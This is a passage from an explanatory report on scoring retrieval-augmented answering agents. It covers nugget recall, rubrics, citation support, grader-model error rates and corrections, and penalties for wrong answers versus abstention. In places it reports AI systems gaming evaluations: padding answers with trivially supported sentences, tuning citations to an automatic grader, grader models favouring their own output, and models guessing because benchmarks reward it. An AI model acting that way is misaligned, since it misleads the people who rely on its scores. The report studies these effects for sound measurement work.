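If the reference is "48 hours written notice", the wrong answer "24 hours written notice" scores 0.75 on token F1 because it shares three of the four words, while the right answer "two days in writing" scores 0 because it shares none. Token F1 is reasonable for short phrases such as a person's full name, where a missing middle name should lower the score only slightly, but not for rules that depend on one number or on the word "not".

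Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, tested such failures. They had a small language model rewrite reference answers in eight ways, some of which kept the meaning, such as using synonyms, and some of which changed it, such as altering a number. After checking 500 of the rewrites by hand, they used the area under the curve (AUC) to calculate how well each measure separated the two kinds. The AUC is the probability that a rewrite with the same meaning scores higher than one with a different meaning, so it is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for random guessing.

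On changed numbers, token F1 had an AUC of 0.111, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because an answer with one altered digit shares more words with the reference than a correct paraphrase does. BERTScore, the embedding measure from the previous section, was among the best overall but scored only 0.297 to 0.381 on negation. A language model asked to compare the meanings scored 0.695 on negation and 0.828 on synonyms. These figures are rough because the 500 answers were divided among eight kinds of change, with only about 60 for each. Still, the failures on numbers and negation are consistent with how the measures work, and a team that chose a measure by its overall score would have missed them.

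### Grading against a reference

Most evaluators now give a grader model the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and ask whether the two answers agree. The grader may return a yes or no, or a score. In *RAGalyst*, for example, the grader gives a score from 0 to 1 with a written reason. This method accepts "two days" for "48 hours", so it suits short answers that people can word in many ways.

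A single grade is less informative for long answers. A score of 0.7 for the transfer plan doesn't show which step is missing, or whether that step matters more than a clumsy sentence. A yes-or-no verdict forces the grader to decide how many omissions make a plan wrong, and two graders may choose different limits. Grader models also make mistakes, which the next section measures.

### Key facts and rubrics

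For longer answers, an evaluator can list the facts a good answer should contain and check for each one. TREC introduced this method in 2003 for questions that ask for a description, and calls the facts nuggets. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in two steps. An assessor first writes the list from the relevant documents and labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The assessor then reads each answer and marks which nuggets it contains.

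The assessor matches meanings, so an answer gets credit for a fact in any wording, which *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives as the method's advantage over string matching. In the current TREC version, an answer can state a nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score, strict vital recall, counts only vital nuggets that the answer states in full:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully stated}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

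A second score does the same for vital and okay nuggets together. Ren's key-fact recall for the midwives' assistant is more lenient because it also counts partial mentions.

Nuggets suit explanations, plans and summaries, but preparing them takes a lot of time. Assessors at TREC 2024 needed about two and a half hours per topic to write a list from scratch, and about an hour to edit one drafted by a language model. The score measures only recall, so an answer that states every vital fact and adds three false ones still gets 1.0. Assessors also take the nuggets from documents in the corpus, so an outdated document can produce an outdated nugget. If the old notice policy were the source, the agent would get credit for answering "24 hours".

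A weighted rubric extends the list. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, which is negative for things the answer should not do, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Rubric score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

A rubric can score an agent's conduct as well as the facts in its answer, so rubrics suit advice and other answers where both matter. For the gas question, a rubric could give most of its points for telling the tenant not to wait and for passing the case to a person. The weakness of rubrics is that someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can change which of two systems ranks higher.

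### A key-fact score worked by hand

Suppose the agent answers the transfer question like this: "Agree a repayment plan with us and keep to it for six months. Then apply to the allocations panel, which meets once a month. Give up your present flat when you apply." The last step is dangerous because the panel may refuse the application, which would leave the tenant with no home.

The association gives two points for each vital fact, one for each optional fact, and minus five for harmful advice.

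| Statement | Kind | Weight | In the answer? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree a repayment plan | Vital | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Keep to it for six months | Vital | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Pass an inspection of the present flat | Vital | 2 | No | 0 |
| Apply to the allocations panel | Vital | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| The panel meets once a month | Optional | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| A housing officer can help with the form | Optional | 1 | No | 0 |
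| Give up the present flat before the panel decides | Harmful | −5 | Yes | −5 |
| **Total** | | **10 available** | | **2** |

Strict vital recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and recall for all six useful facts is 4/6, or 0.67, but neither measures the risk that the answer could make someone homeless. The rubric score is 0.2 with the penalty and would be 0.7 without it.

The penalty doesn't entirely solve the problem. An answer with all six useful facts and the same harmful sentence would score 0.5, while a harmless answer with only two vital facts would score 0.4. The association would surely prefer to send the harmless one. A larger penalty would reverse their ranking, but it is simpler to fail any answer that contains harmful advice and report the number of such answers separately.

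The marks in the table also don't depend on order, although the tenant asked what must happen first. An answer that put applying to the panel before the repayment plan would get the same marks. If the order matters, it needs its own criterion, such as "applies to the panel only after six months of payments".

### Checking support claim by claim

None of these measures looks at the agent's sources. To score support, an evaluator or a grader model usually takes four steps:

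1. **Split the answer into claims.** Each claim should be a single statement that makes sense alone, so "it" becomes "the association".
2. **Choose the evidence.** This may be everything the agent retrieved, or only the passage it cited for that claim.
3. **Judge each claim.** The test is whether the evidence states or implies the claim, whatever the judge happens to know about the subject.
4. **Calculate the share of supported claims.**

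Measured against everything the agent retrieved, the result is called faithfulness:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The answer "We give 48 hours' written notice, and you can change the date once" makes three claims: the notice period is 48 hours, the notice is in writing, and the tenant can change the date once. If the retrieved policy supports only the first two, faithfulness is 2/3. An answer that only declines makes no factual claims, so the formula would divide by zero. Refusals therefore need separate scoring, which a later section covers.

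The third step is difficult even for people. At TREC 2024, assessors sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported when nothing in the passage supported it. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, suspect that the assessors relied on what they already knew about the topic, which would mean they were judging correctness instead of support. Assessors also missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage.

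Citations need a stricter test than faithfulness, since a claim may have support somewhere in the retrieved text while its citation leads to the wrong page. Citation precision is the share of citations that back the sentence they belong to. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have such backing. TREC judges whole sentences, not claims, and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. With *s* for these grades,

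$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum s}{\text{number of citations}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum s}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

Thakur and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer. The first sentence has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The grades add up to 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5. Precision falls when an agent adds citations that don't support its sentences, and recall falls when it leaves sentences uncited.

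To save labour, TREC's assessors check only the first citation in each sentence, which is a problem for answers that combine documents. If the agent writes "Keep to the plan for six months and then pass the inspection" and cites the arrears procedure and the inspection checklist, the two documents together support the whole sentence, but an assessor who reads only the first would mark it as partly supported.

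Support also doesn't measure whether a sentence is worth reading. One request at TREC 2025 was about sport's effect on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. The organisers' example of a fully supported sentence only restates that sport's effect on society includes those topics. An agent can raise its support score by padding its answer with sentences like this.

### RAGAS, RAGChecker and later corrections

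Much of this vocabulary became standard through RAGAS (2023), a software framework that uses a language model for scoring. It popularised three scores: faithfulness, answer relevance (whether the answer addresses the question) and context relevance (whether the retrieved text is free of irrelevant material). None of them requires a reference answer, so a team can use them on real users' questions from the first day. But without a reference answer, they can't be used to check whether a policy is current. An answer of "24 hours" that cites the old policy would get full marks for faithfulness and probably for relevance too.

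RAGChecker (2024) added the missing comparison. It splits the agent's answer and the reference into claims, then checks each of the agent's claims against both the reference and the retrieved text. This sorts the claims into the same four groups as the table at the start of this section, and RAGChecker names three of them. Correct claims without support are "self-knowledge", wrong claims without support are "hallucination", and the share of wrong claims that the retrieved text does support is "noise sensitivity". The word "noise" is a little misleading for the housing archive, where the old policy is on exactly the right subject. RAGChecker's faithfulness score counts every supported claim, right or wrong.

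Later work has mostly corrected these frameworks without replacing them. *RAGalyst* still used RAGAS as its main baseline in November 2025, describing it as the only actively maintained framework of its kind. It kept RAGAS's faithfulness and answer relevance, but added a grader that compares answers with a reference and adjusted the grader's instructions to agree better with human scores. Another framework, ARES, uses a small set of human-labelled examples to correct its graders' scores and calculate confidence intervals. Both changes address a weakness of RAGAS, whose scores depend on the judgement of whichever language model calculates them.

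Tests by Mehta and colleagues suggest that this judgement is weak on negation. Faithfulness had an AUC of only 0.542 on negation, compared with 0.854 on changed numbers, where it was the best of any measure they tried. A checker that catches "24" in place of "48" might still pass "you do not need to be at home" when the policy requires you to be there.

### Results from the TREC RAG track

Since 2024, TREC has run a track that scores nuggets and support with both human assessors and language models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the second year's results. Participants received 105 requests, each two or three sentences long and covering several subtopics, like the one about sport. Their systems had to answer each request in at most 400 words from a fixed collection of web passages, with citations for each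 sentence. Research groups submitted 51 sets of answers from complete RAG systems and 25 from systems that used search results from the organisers.

Several language models drafted the nuggets from the relevant documents, and NIST's assessors then edited them. For 22 of the requests, the assessors marked by hand which nuggets appeared in the answers of 20 systems. For 17 requests, they judged whether each sentence's first citation supported it. The table shows five of these systems. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully states at least one of its nuggets.

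| System | Vital nuggets stated | Subtopics covered | Citation support | Average of nuggets and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

Even the most complete system, Kun-Third, stated only 39% of the vital nuggets, though it touched on 70% of the subtopics. The four systems with the best support all finished in the bottom six for vital nuggets. One likely reason is that a system can score well on support by staying close to a few passages, which leaves most of the request unanswered. The rule about first citations may also have penalised systems that combined several documents in one sentence. With so few requests, small differences between systems mean little,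 but the gap between 6% and 39% is large.

Automatic scoring reproduced the ranking of systems much better than it reproduced the scores of single answers. The organisers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In 2024, a fully automatic nugget score had a τ of 0.887 with a score based on nuggets that assessors had edited and matched to answers by hand, so the two methods agreed on about 94% of pairs. Within a single topic, the average τ was 0.490, rising to 0.662 when the language model matched answers to nuggets that people had edited. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic version is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

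Support scores followed a similar pattern in 2024. GPT-4o and human assessors ranked systems similarly (τ above 0.79), but they gave the same label to only 56% of sentences when the assessors worked from scratch. Agreement rose to 72% when assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, perhaps partly because the label influenced them.

Upadhyay and colleagues again found strong agreement between automatic and human rankings in 2025, but the scores themselves differed. With the same edited nuggets, automatic matching gave all 20 systems a higher vital score than the assessors did. Kun-Third, for example, scored 0.48 instead of 0.39. In 2024 the language model had been stricter than the assessors. The automatic support grader was also more lenient than people in 2025, giving Kun-Third 0.50 instead of 0.36. A team can therefore compare two systems scored in the same way, but should not compare an automatic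 score with a human one or apply a pass mark set for one to the other.

A system can also be tuned to score well with an automatic grader. In *Insider Knowledge* (2026), researchers filtered their system's citations with a check similar to the one used in RAGTIME, another TREC track with an automatic grader. The system's support score rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and its different versions scored almost the same. When human assessors scored the researchers' entries in the RAG track, citation precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

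### Why a single average hides supported wrong answers

Many teams want a single score, but averaging correctness and support can rank a system highly even when its answers omit most of the essential information. Among the 20 TREC systems, the three with the highest averages ranked 16th, 17th and 20th for vital nuggets. An average would put no-llm-refined well ahead of Kun-Third, although no-llm-refined's answers left out 94% of what the assessors considered essential.

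A harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, would correct this ranking. It gives no-llm-refined 0.11 and Kun-Third 0.38. But it still starts from two averages, which do not show whether the wrong answers were the supported ones. Imagine two agents that each answer 100 questions:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 80 | 60 |
| Correct but unsupported | 0 | 20 |
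| Supported but wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 |
| **Total correct** | **80** | **80** |
| **Total supported** | **80** | **80** |

Both agents score 80% for correctness and 80% for support, so any formula that combines the two totals gives them the same score. If a share *c* of answers is correct and a share *s* is supported, the share that is supported but wrong can be anywhere from max(0, *s* − *c*) to min(*s*, 1 − *c*), which here is 0 to 20% of all answers.

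The difference matters if the housing association blocks every unsupported answer and sends those questions to staff. Agent A would then give tenants 80 answers, all of them correct. Agent B would also give 80 answers, but 20 would be wrong, and each of those would cite a document that supports it.

To find those 20, an evaluator has to judge both correctness and support for the same answers and count how many fall into each combination. The evaluator can't get that count from the published TREC averages, because nuggets are facts that an answer should contain, while support grades apply to the sentences it does contain. RAGChecker's double check can provide the count for individual claims if someone keeps the reference answers current. The evaluator may then find that some of Agent B's errors come from documents like the old notice policy, which the association can remove from the archive.

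## Checking the automated grader against people

A grader model can be stricter or more lenient than people, as at TREC. A team that relies on one therefore needs people to mark some of the same answers, and has to look at where their marks differ from the model's.

### Why overall agreement misleads

Ren made this comparison for the midwives' assistant. Five candidate graders each judged 6,853 cases from the medical test HealthBench. Each case had a question, an answer and one criterion that physicians had already marked as met or not met.

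Physicians marked most criteria as met. A grader that always says "met", without reading anything, would agree with them 85.2% of the time and never catch a failure. Ren therefore split the agreement in two. Sensitivity is the share of correct items that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong items that it fails:

$$q_1 = \text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct items passed}}{\text{all correct items}} \qquad\qquad q_0 = \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{wrong items failed}}{\text{all wrong items}}$$

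The terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" come from medical testing and can be confusing here because a "positive" result is a pass. Specificity therefore measures how well a grader catches failures.

| Grader | Overall agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.48 |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.49 |
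| gpt-oss-120b (deployed) | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.32 |
| Always "not met" | 14.8% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement with physicians but misses more than half of the failures. GPT-5 agrees with physicians less often than the grader that always outputs "met", but it catches the most failures of the five.

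Ren chose gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Out of 100 typical criteria, physicians would mark 85 as met and 15 as not met. The grader would catch 10 of the 15 failures and wrongly fail 14 of the other 85, so 14 of the 24 failures it reported would be false alarms.

The table covers only the criteria on which physicians agreed. Physicians marked 77% of all cases as met, so the disputed criteria have a larger share of "not met" marks than those in the table.

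### What kappa adds

The last column, which follows from Ren's figures, is Cohen's kappa. It measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. With *p<sub>o</sub>* for the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The deployed grader passes 76.3% of these criteria and physicians pass 85.2%. If their verdicts were independent, they would both pass 65.0% of the criteria (0.763 × 0.852) and both fail 3.5%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p<sub>e</sub>*, is 0.685. The observed agreement is 0.816, so kappa is (0.816 − 0.685) / (1 − 0.685), or 0.42.

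Kappa identifies the two graders that never read the answers, since both score 0. But it also depends on how common failures are, and when failures are rare, missing them lowers kappa only a little. It ranks GPT-5 last and Nemotron first, even though Nemotron passes 45% of the failures. For a team that mainly wants to catch bad answers, specificity is a better way to choose a grader.

Ren chose gpt-oss-120b mainly because its overall pass rate came closest to the physicians', at 3.8 points below. GPT-5 was nearly 19 points below. This is a weak reason, because wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out. On the criteria in the table, Nemotron's pass rate would be 85.8%, almost the same as the physicians', even though many of its passes are wrong. Ren's other reasons are better. The grader is reasonably balanced, and it is an open model that anyone can run again. But Ren did not have clinicians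 check its grading of the assistant's own answers, where its error rates may differ.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

If a grader's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct its pass rate. Write *θ* for the true share of correct items and *p* for the share that the grader passes. Some of those passes are correct items and the rest are wrong items that slipped through:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = \theta(q_0 + q_1 - 1) + (1 - q_0)$$

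Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to grader models. Suppose Ren's grader passes 70% of a system's criteria. With a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.679,

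$$\theta = \frac{0.70 + 0.679 - 1}{0.84 + 0.679 - 1} = \frac{0.379}{0.519} \approx 0.73$$

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They cancel exactly when the true rate is 67%. Below that, the grader scores the system too high, so an observed 50% is corrected to 34%. Above 67%, it scores the system too low. An observed 90% would be corrected to an impossible 112%, because this grader would pass only 84% of a perfect system's criteria. Lee and colleagues cap such results at 100%, but a result that far above 100% also suggests that the error rates do not fit the system under test.

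The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When *J* is 0.519, a one-point difference in the observed rate becomes almost two points after correction. GPT-5's *J* is 0.520, so the correction would remove most of the disadvantage of its strictness.

The formula corrects only the average. If the grader passes a reply that tells a tenant who smells gas to wait for the inspection, the corrected average will not identify that reply.

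Correction also makes the estimate less certain, because people have to measure the error rates on a limited sample. If the grader marks *n* answers, and people have also marked *m<sub>1</sub>* correct and *m<sub>0</sub>* wrong ones, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

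Suppose the housing association's grader has the same error rates as Ren's and passes 70% of 500 answers, and staff have marked 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The raw 70% appears accurate to within 4 points, but correcting for the grader's errors gives 73%, which is accurate only to within about 14 points.

If the staff had ignored the grader and marked 200 answers chosen at random, they would have known the true rate to within about 6 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader beats people alone for the same amount of human marking. To do so, even with unlimited answers to grade, a grader that is equally good at passing correct answers and failing wrong ones has to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval,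 an easier set of comparisons.

If only 15% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 for staff to mark will include about 30 wrong ones, too few to measure specificity well. Looking for more only among the answers the grader failed makes specificity look better than it is, because this leaves out every wrong answer the grader passed.

### When the grader treats two systems differently

The formula assumes that the grader passes the same share of correct answers, and fails the same share of wrong ones, for the system under test as for the answers that people marked. The share of answers that are correct can differ between the two sets.

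When the grader has the same error rates on both systems, the corrected difference between them is the observed difference divided by *J*. For any grader better than chance, this widens the gap but never changes which system is ahead. If the grader has put the wrong system first, the correction increases that system's lead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example in which two small models answered multiple-choice biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with an answer key. The grader, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning without the final letter and judged whether it led to the right answer.

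| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Grader's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Observed pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the raw scores put it about 13 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference contained only values that favored Qwen. The grader had rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's.

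Giving each model its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts from the human marks and uses the grader only to adjust them:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{marked}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the share of human-marked answers that are correct, and the bracket is the difference between the grader's pass rates on the unmarked and marked answers. The weight *λ* approaches zero when the grader is poor, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human marks. This method put Gemma ahead, though by 15 points instead of 5.

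Checking whether the error rates differ is not always enough. On mathematics questions, Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead of Qwen. The grader's *J* differed so little between the two models that the difference could have been chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends marking answers from every system compared and publishing the grader's error rates for each, with their uncertainty. To find out whether a new agent is better than the old one, the housing association's staff should mark some answers from both.

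### How MADQA calibrated its grader

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of questions about PDF collections, and describes in unusual detail how the researchers checked its grader. They first tried a string-matching score that tolerates small spelling differences. Even after they added alternative reference answers, people judged 35% of the answers that scored zero to be correct.

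The researchers then combined exact matching with grading by a language model. An answer that exactly matches a reference passes immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the rest as correct, partly correct or incorrect, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The researchers repeatedly reviewed 100 sample answers and rewrote the grader's instructions wherever its grades differed from human grades, for instance over lists and missing units. Agreement with human grades on answers outside this sample rose from 82% to 90%.

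About half of all answers matched exactly, and including them would have inflated the agreement. Without them, the weighted kappa was 0.88, with confusing "correct" and "incorrect" counting four times as much as confusing either with "partly correct".

On 200 answers marked by people, the grader had a sensitivity of 0.980 and a specificity of 1.000. The researchers applied the correction from Lee and colleagues, which here means dividing by 0.98, so an observed 80% becomes 81.6%. The grader may still pass some wrong answers, because the sample is too small to rule that out. If 100 of the 200 answers were wrong, the true rate of false passes could still be about 3%.

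MADQA applies the same grader error rates to every system, and its grader belongs to the same model family as its highest-scoring agent, Gemini 3 Pro. The grader makes so few errors that favouritism could have little effect on the scores, though favouritism would be a concern with a grader as error-prone as Mistral Large is on biology. MADQA's answers are names, numbers and short lists copied from documents, which are much easier to grade than medical advice or a transfer plan.

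### Preference for a model's own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, including its own, without being told which model wrote each one. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

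All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. How often a model ranks itself first is a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other models also ranked it first, and its bias was below average at 0.97 places.

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names, the bias fell by only 0.09 places. Models may favor a familiar style, or they may make the same mistakes when grading as when answering. For example, a model that has learned the wrong dose will write it in an answer and then mark it as right. The study's physician review is unfinished, so its results cannot yet separate these explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference against separate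 grader models, finds that both writing style and the data used in later training affect it.

Precise criteria do not remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test, and counted how often each grader passed output that had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 78% more likely to make this mistake for its own code than for code from unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times more likely. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests overall, so its ratio compares two small error rates. On a set of simpler instructions, such as "no commas", the bias was clear for only two of the twelve graders.

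When grading its own answers on HealthBench, GPT-5 raised its score by 4 to 5 points out of 100 relative to a majority vote of five models, and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 11. The two Llama models showed no self-preference. Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most prone to self-preference, which matters for an agent that has to refer reports of gas leaks to a person.

The usual remedy is to choose a grader from another model family, as Jonah and colleagues did, or to take a majority vote of several graders. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A grader from another family can still be unfair. Graders also do not always favour models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, a second grader, Gemma 4 31B, passed only 75% of the correct answers from its relative Gemma 3, but 98% of those from Qwen.

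### Length and confident wording

In the same study of physicians' questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer answers may have been more complete, so this does not prove that graders reward padding. An experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite provides better evidence, because long answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

The evidence on confident wording is thinner. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that graders reward an authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, but describes the size of the effect only as "variable". It suggests adding a criterion that rewards appropriate hedging, but the agent could then learn to hedge answers that the archive states plainly.

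A team can test whether an answer's confidence or length affects its own grader's decisions. Staff could take 50 wrong answers, have each rewritten in a cautious, a confident and a longer version, check that the facts are unchanged, and compare how many answers of each version the grader passes.

### One model family in every role

Self-preference becomes harder to detect when models also write the test. In *RAGalyst*, one language model agent writes a question from a passage and another writes the reference answer. The framework uses automatic scores for answerability, faithfulness and relevance to choose which pairs to keep, and the grader then relies on those reference answers. Adjusting the grader to match human scores, as the framework does, helps guard against this bias.

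Without a human check, a mistake shared by the models can go undetected at every stage. Suppose a model misreads the arrears procedure and writes a reference answer requiring tenants to make three months of payments instead of six. An agent from the same family may misread it in the same way, and the grader will then mark the agent's answer correct because it matches the reference. The automatic filter can also remove questions that the model wrongly labels unanswerable, and these may be the ones the agent would fail.

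Using a different model family for each role helps with mistakes that only one family makes. For mistakes that families share, someone who knows the rules has to check the reference answers against the documents.

### The case for automated grading

Despite these faults, few teams could do without grader models. Ansari and colleagues collected 13,760 rankings of eight answers each. At two minutes per answer, a physician would need more than 3,600 hours to do the same work. A team that changes its agent every week cannot pay for that many hours each time, but it can pay people to mark a few hundred answers to check the grader, and repeat the check when the agent or the grader changes.

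An automated grader can also be more repeatable than a group of assessors, who may tire or leave. Ren can run the same open model on the same answers next year, whereas a company may change or withdraw a commercial model. Repeatability still needs checking. Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on each test answer because its verdicts varied, but ran Gemma 4 31B only once because it was highly consistent.

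People are not a perfect standard either. Physicians disagreed about some of the HealthBench criteria, and TREC's assessors made mistakes when judging support. The correction formula assumes that human marks are correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the result. The housing association should have two officers independently mark some of the same answers. If they agree on only 85% of the transfer plans, it would make little sense to reject a grader for agreeing with each of them only 85% of the time, provided it catches as many of the bad plans as they do.

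## Scoring a system that may decline to answer

An agent abstains when it declines to answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient, for example by replying "The archive does not contain this information". A grader that marks every reply right or wrong has no suitable mark for an abstention. Whether the agent should have abstained depends on why it had no answer.

| Situation | Example from the housing association | Best behaviour |
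|---|---|---|
| The corpus lacks the answer | A tenant asks about solar panels on a balcony, which no document mentions | Say that the archive does not cover it |
| The search missed the answer | The inspection checklist is in the archive, but the agent's queries did not return it | Search again before giving up |
| The documents conflict | One policy gives 24 hours' notice and another gives 48 | Use the current policy if the dates settle it, or else report the conflict |
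| The question is faulty | "When does my free boiler upgrade expire?", when there is no such upgrade, or "How much notice do I give?", which could mean moving out or cancelling an inspection | Correct the false assumption, or ask what the tenant means |

An agent often cannot tell from its search results alone whether a document is missing or the search failed, but the evaluator can, because staff have labelled the gold documents. If the checklist exists, an agent that declines to answer has failed the tenant, though less badly than one that invents an inspection rule.

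### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to judge whether a model had grounds to answer. A context is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

Relevance is a weaker condition than sufficiency. The transfers policy is relevant to the transfer question, but it leaves out the inspection and the panel's rules. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context is that he lives in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

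The definition requires a plausible answer, not a correct one, so an evaluator can apply it without a reference answer. But it also means the old notice policy, retrieved alone, counts as sufficient context for the wrong answer of 24 hours.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They also found that models declined less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without documents and 18.6% with them.

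Making a model decline whenever its context is insufficient would be too strict, because the leading models in the study still answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a guess could get right, and others depended on a missing fact that the model had already learned. A housing association should expect fewer of these correct answers when the questions are about its own rules.

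### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, so declining to answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better, averaging 0.1 points. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still make things up after training meant to prevent it. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer.

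OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article with the same title, gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

By plain accuracy o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention. They do not think that adding more hallucination tests would solve the problem, because the main benchmarks would still have more influence. That reasoning depends on how much developers care about leaderboards, but guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining on those benchmarks regardless.

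### The penalty rule

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the agent's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-k) = p(1+k) - k$$

Answering pays only if this is above 0, the score for declining, so

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

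With *k* = 3, the threshold is 3/4. An agent that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70%, it loses 0.2. Plain accuracy uses *k* = 0, which makes the threshold 0, so any guess is worth making.

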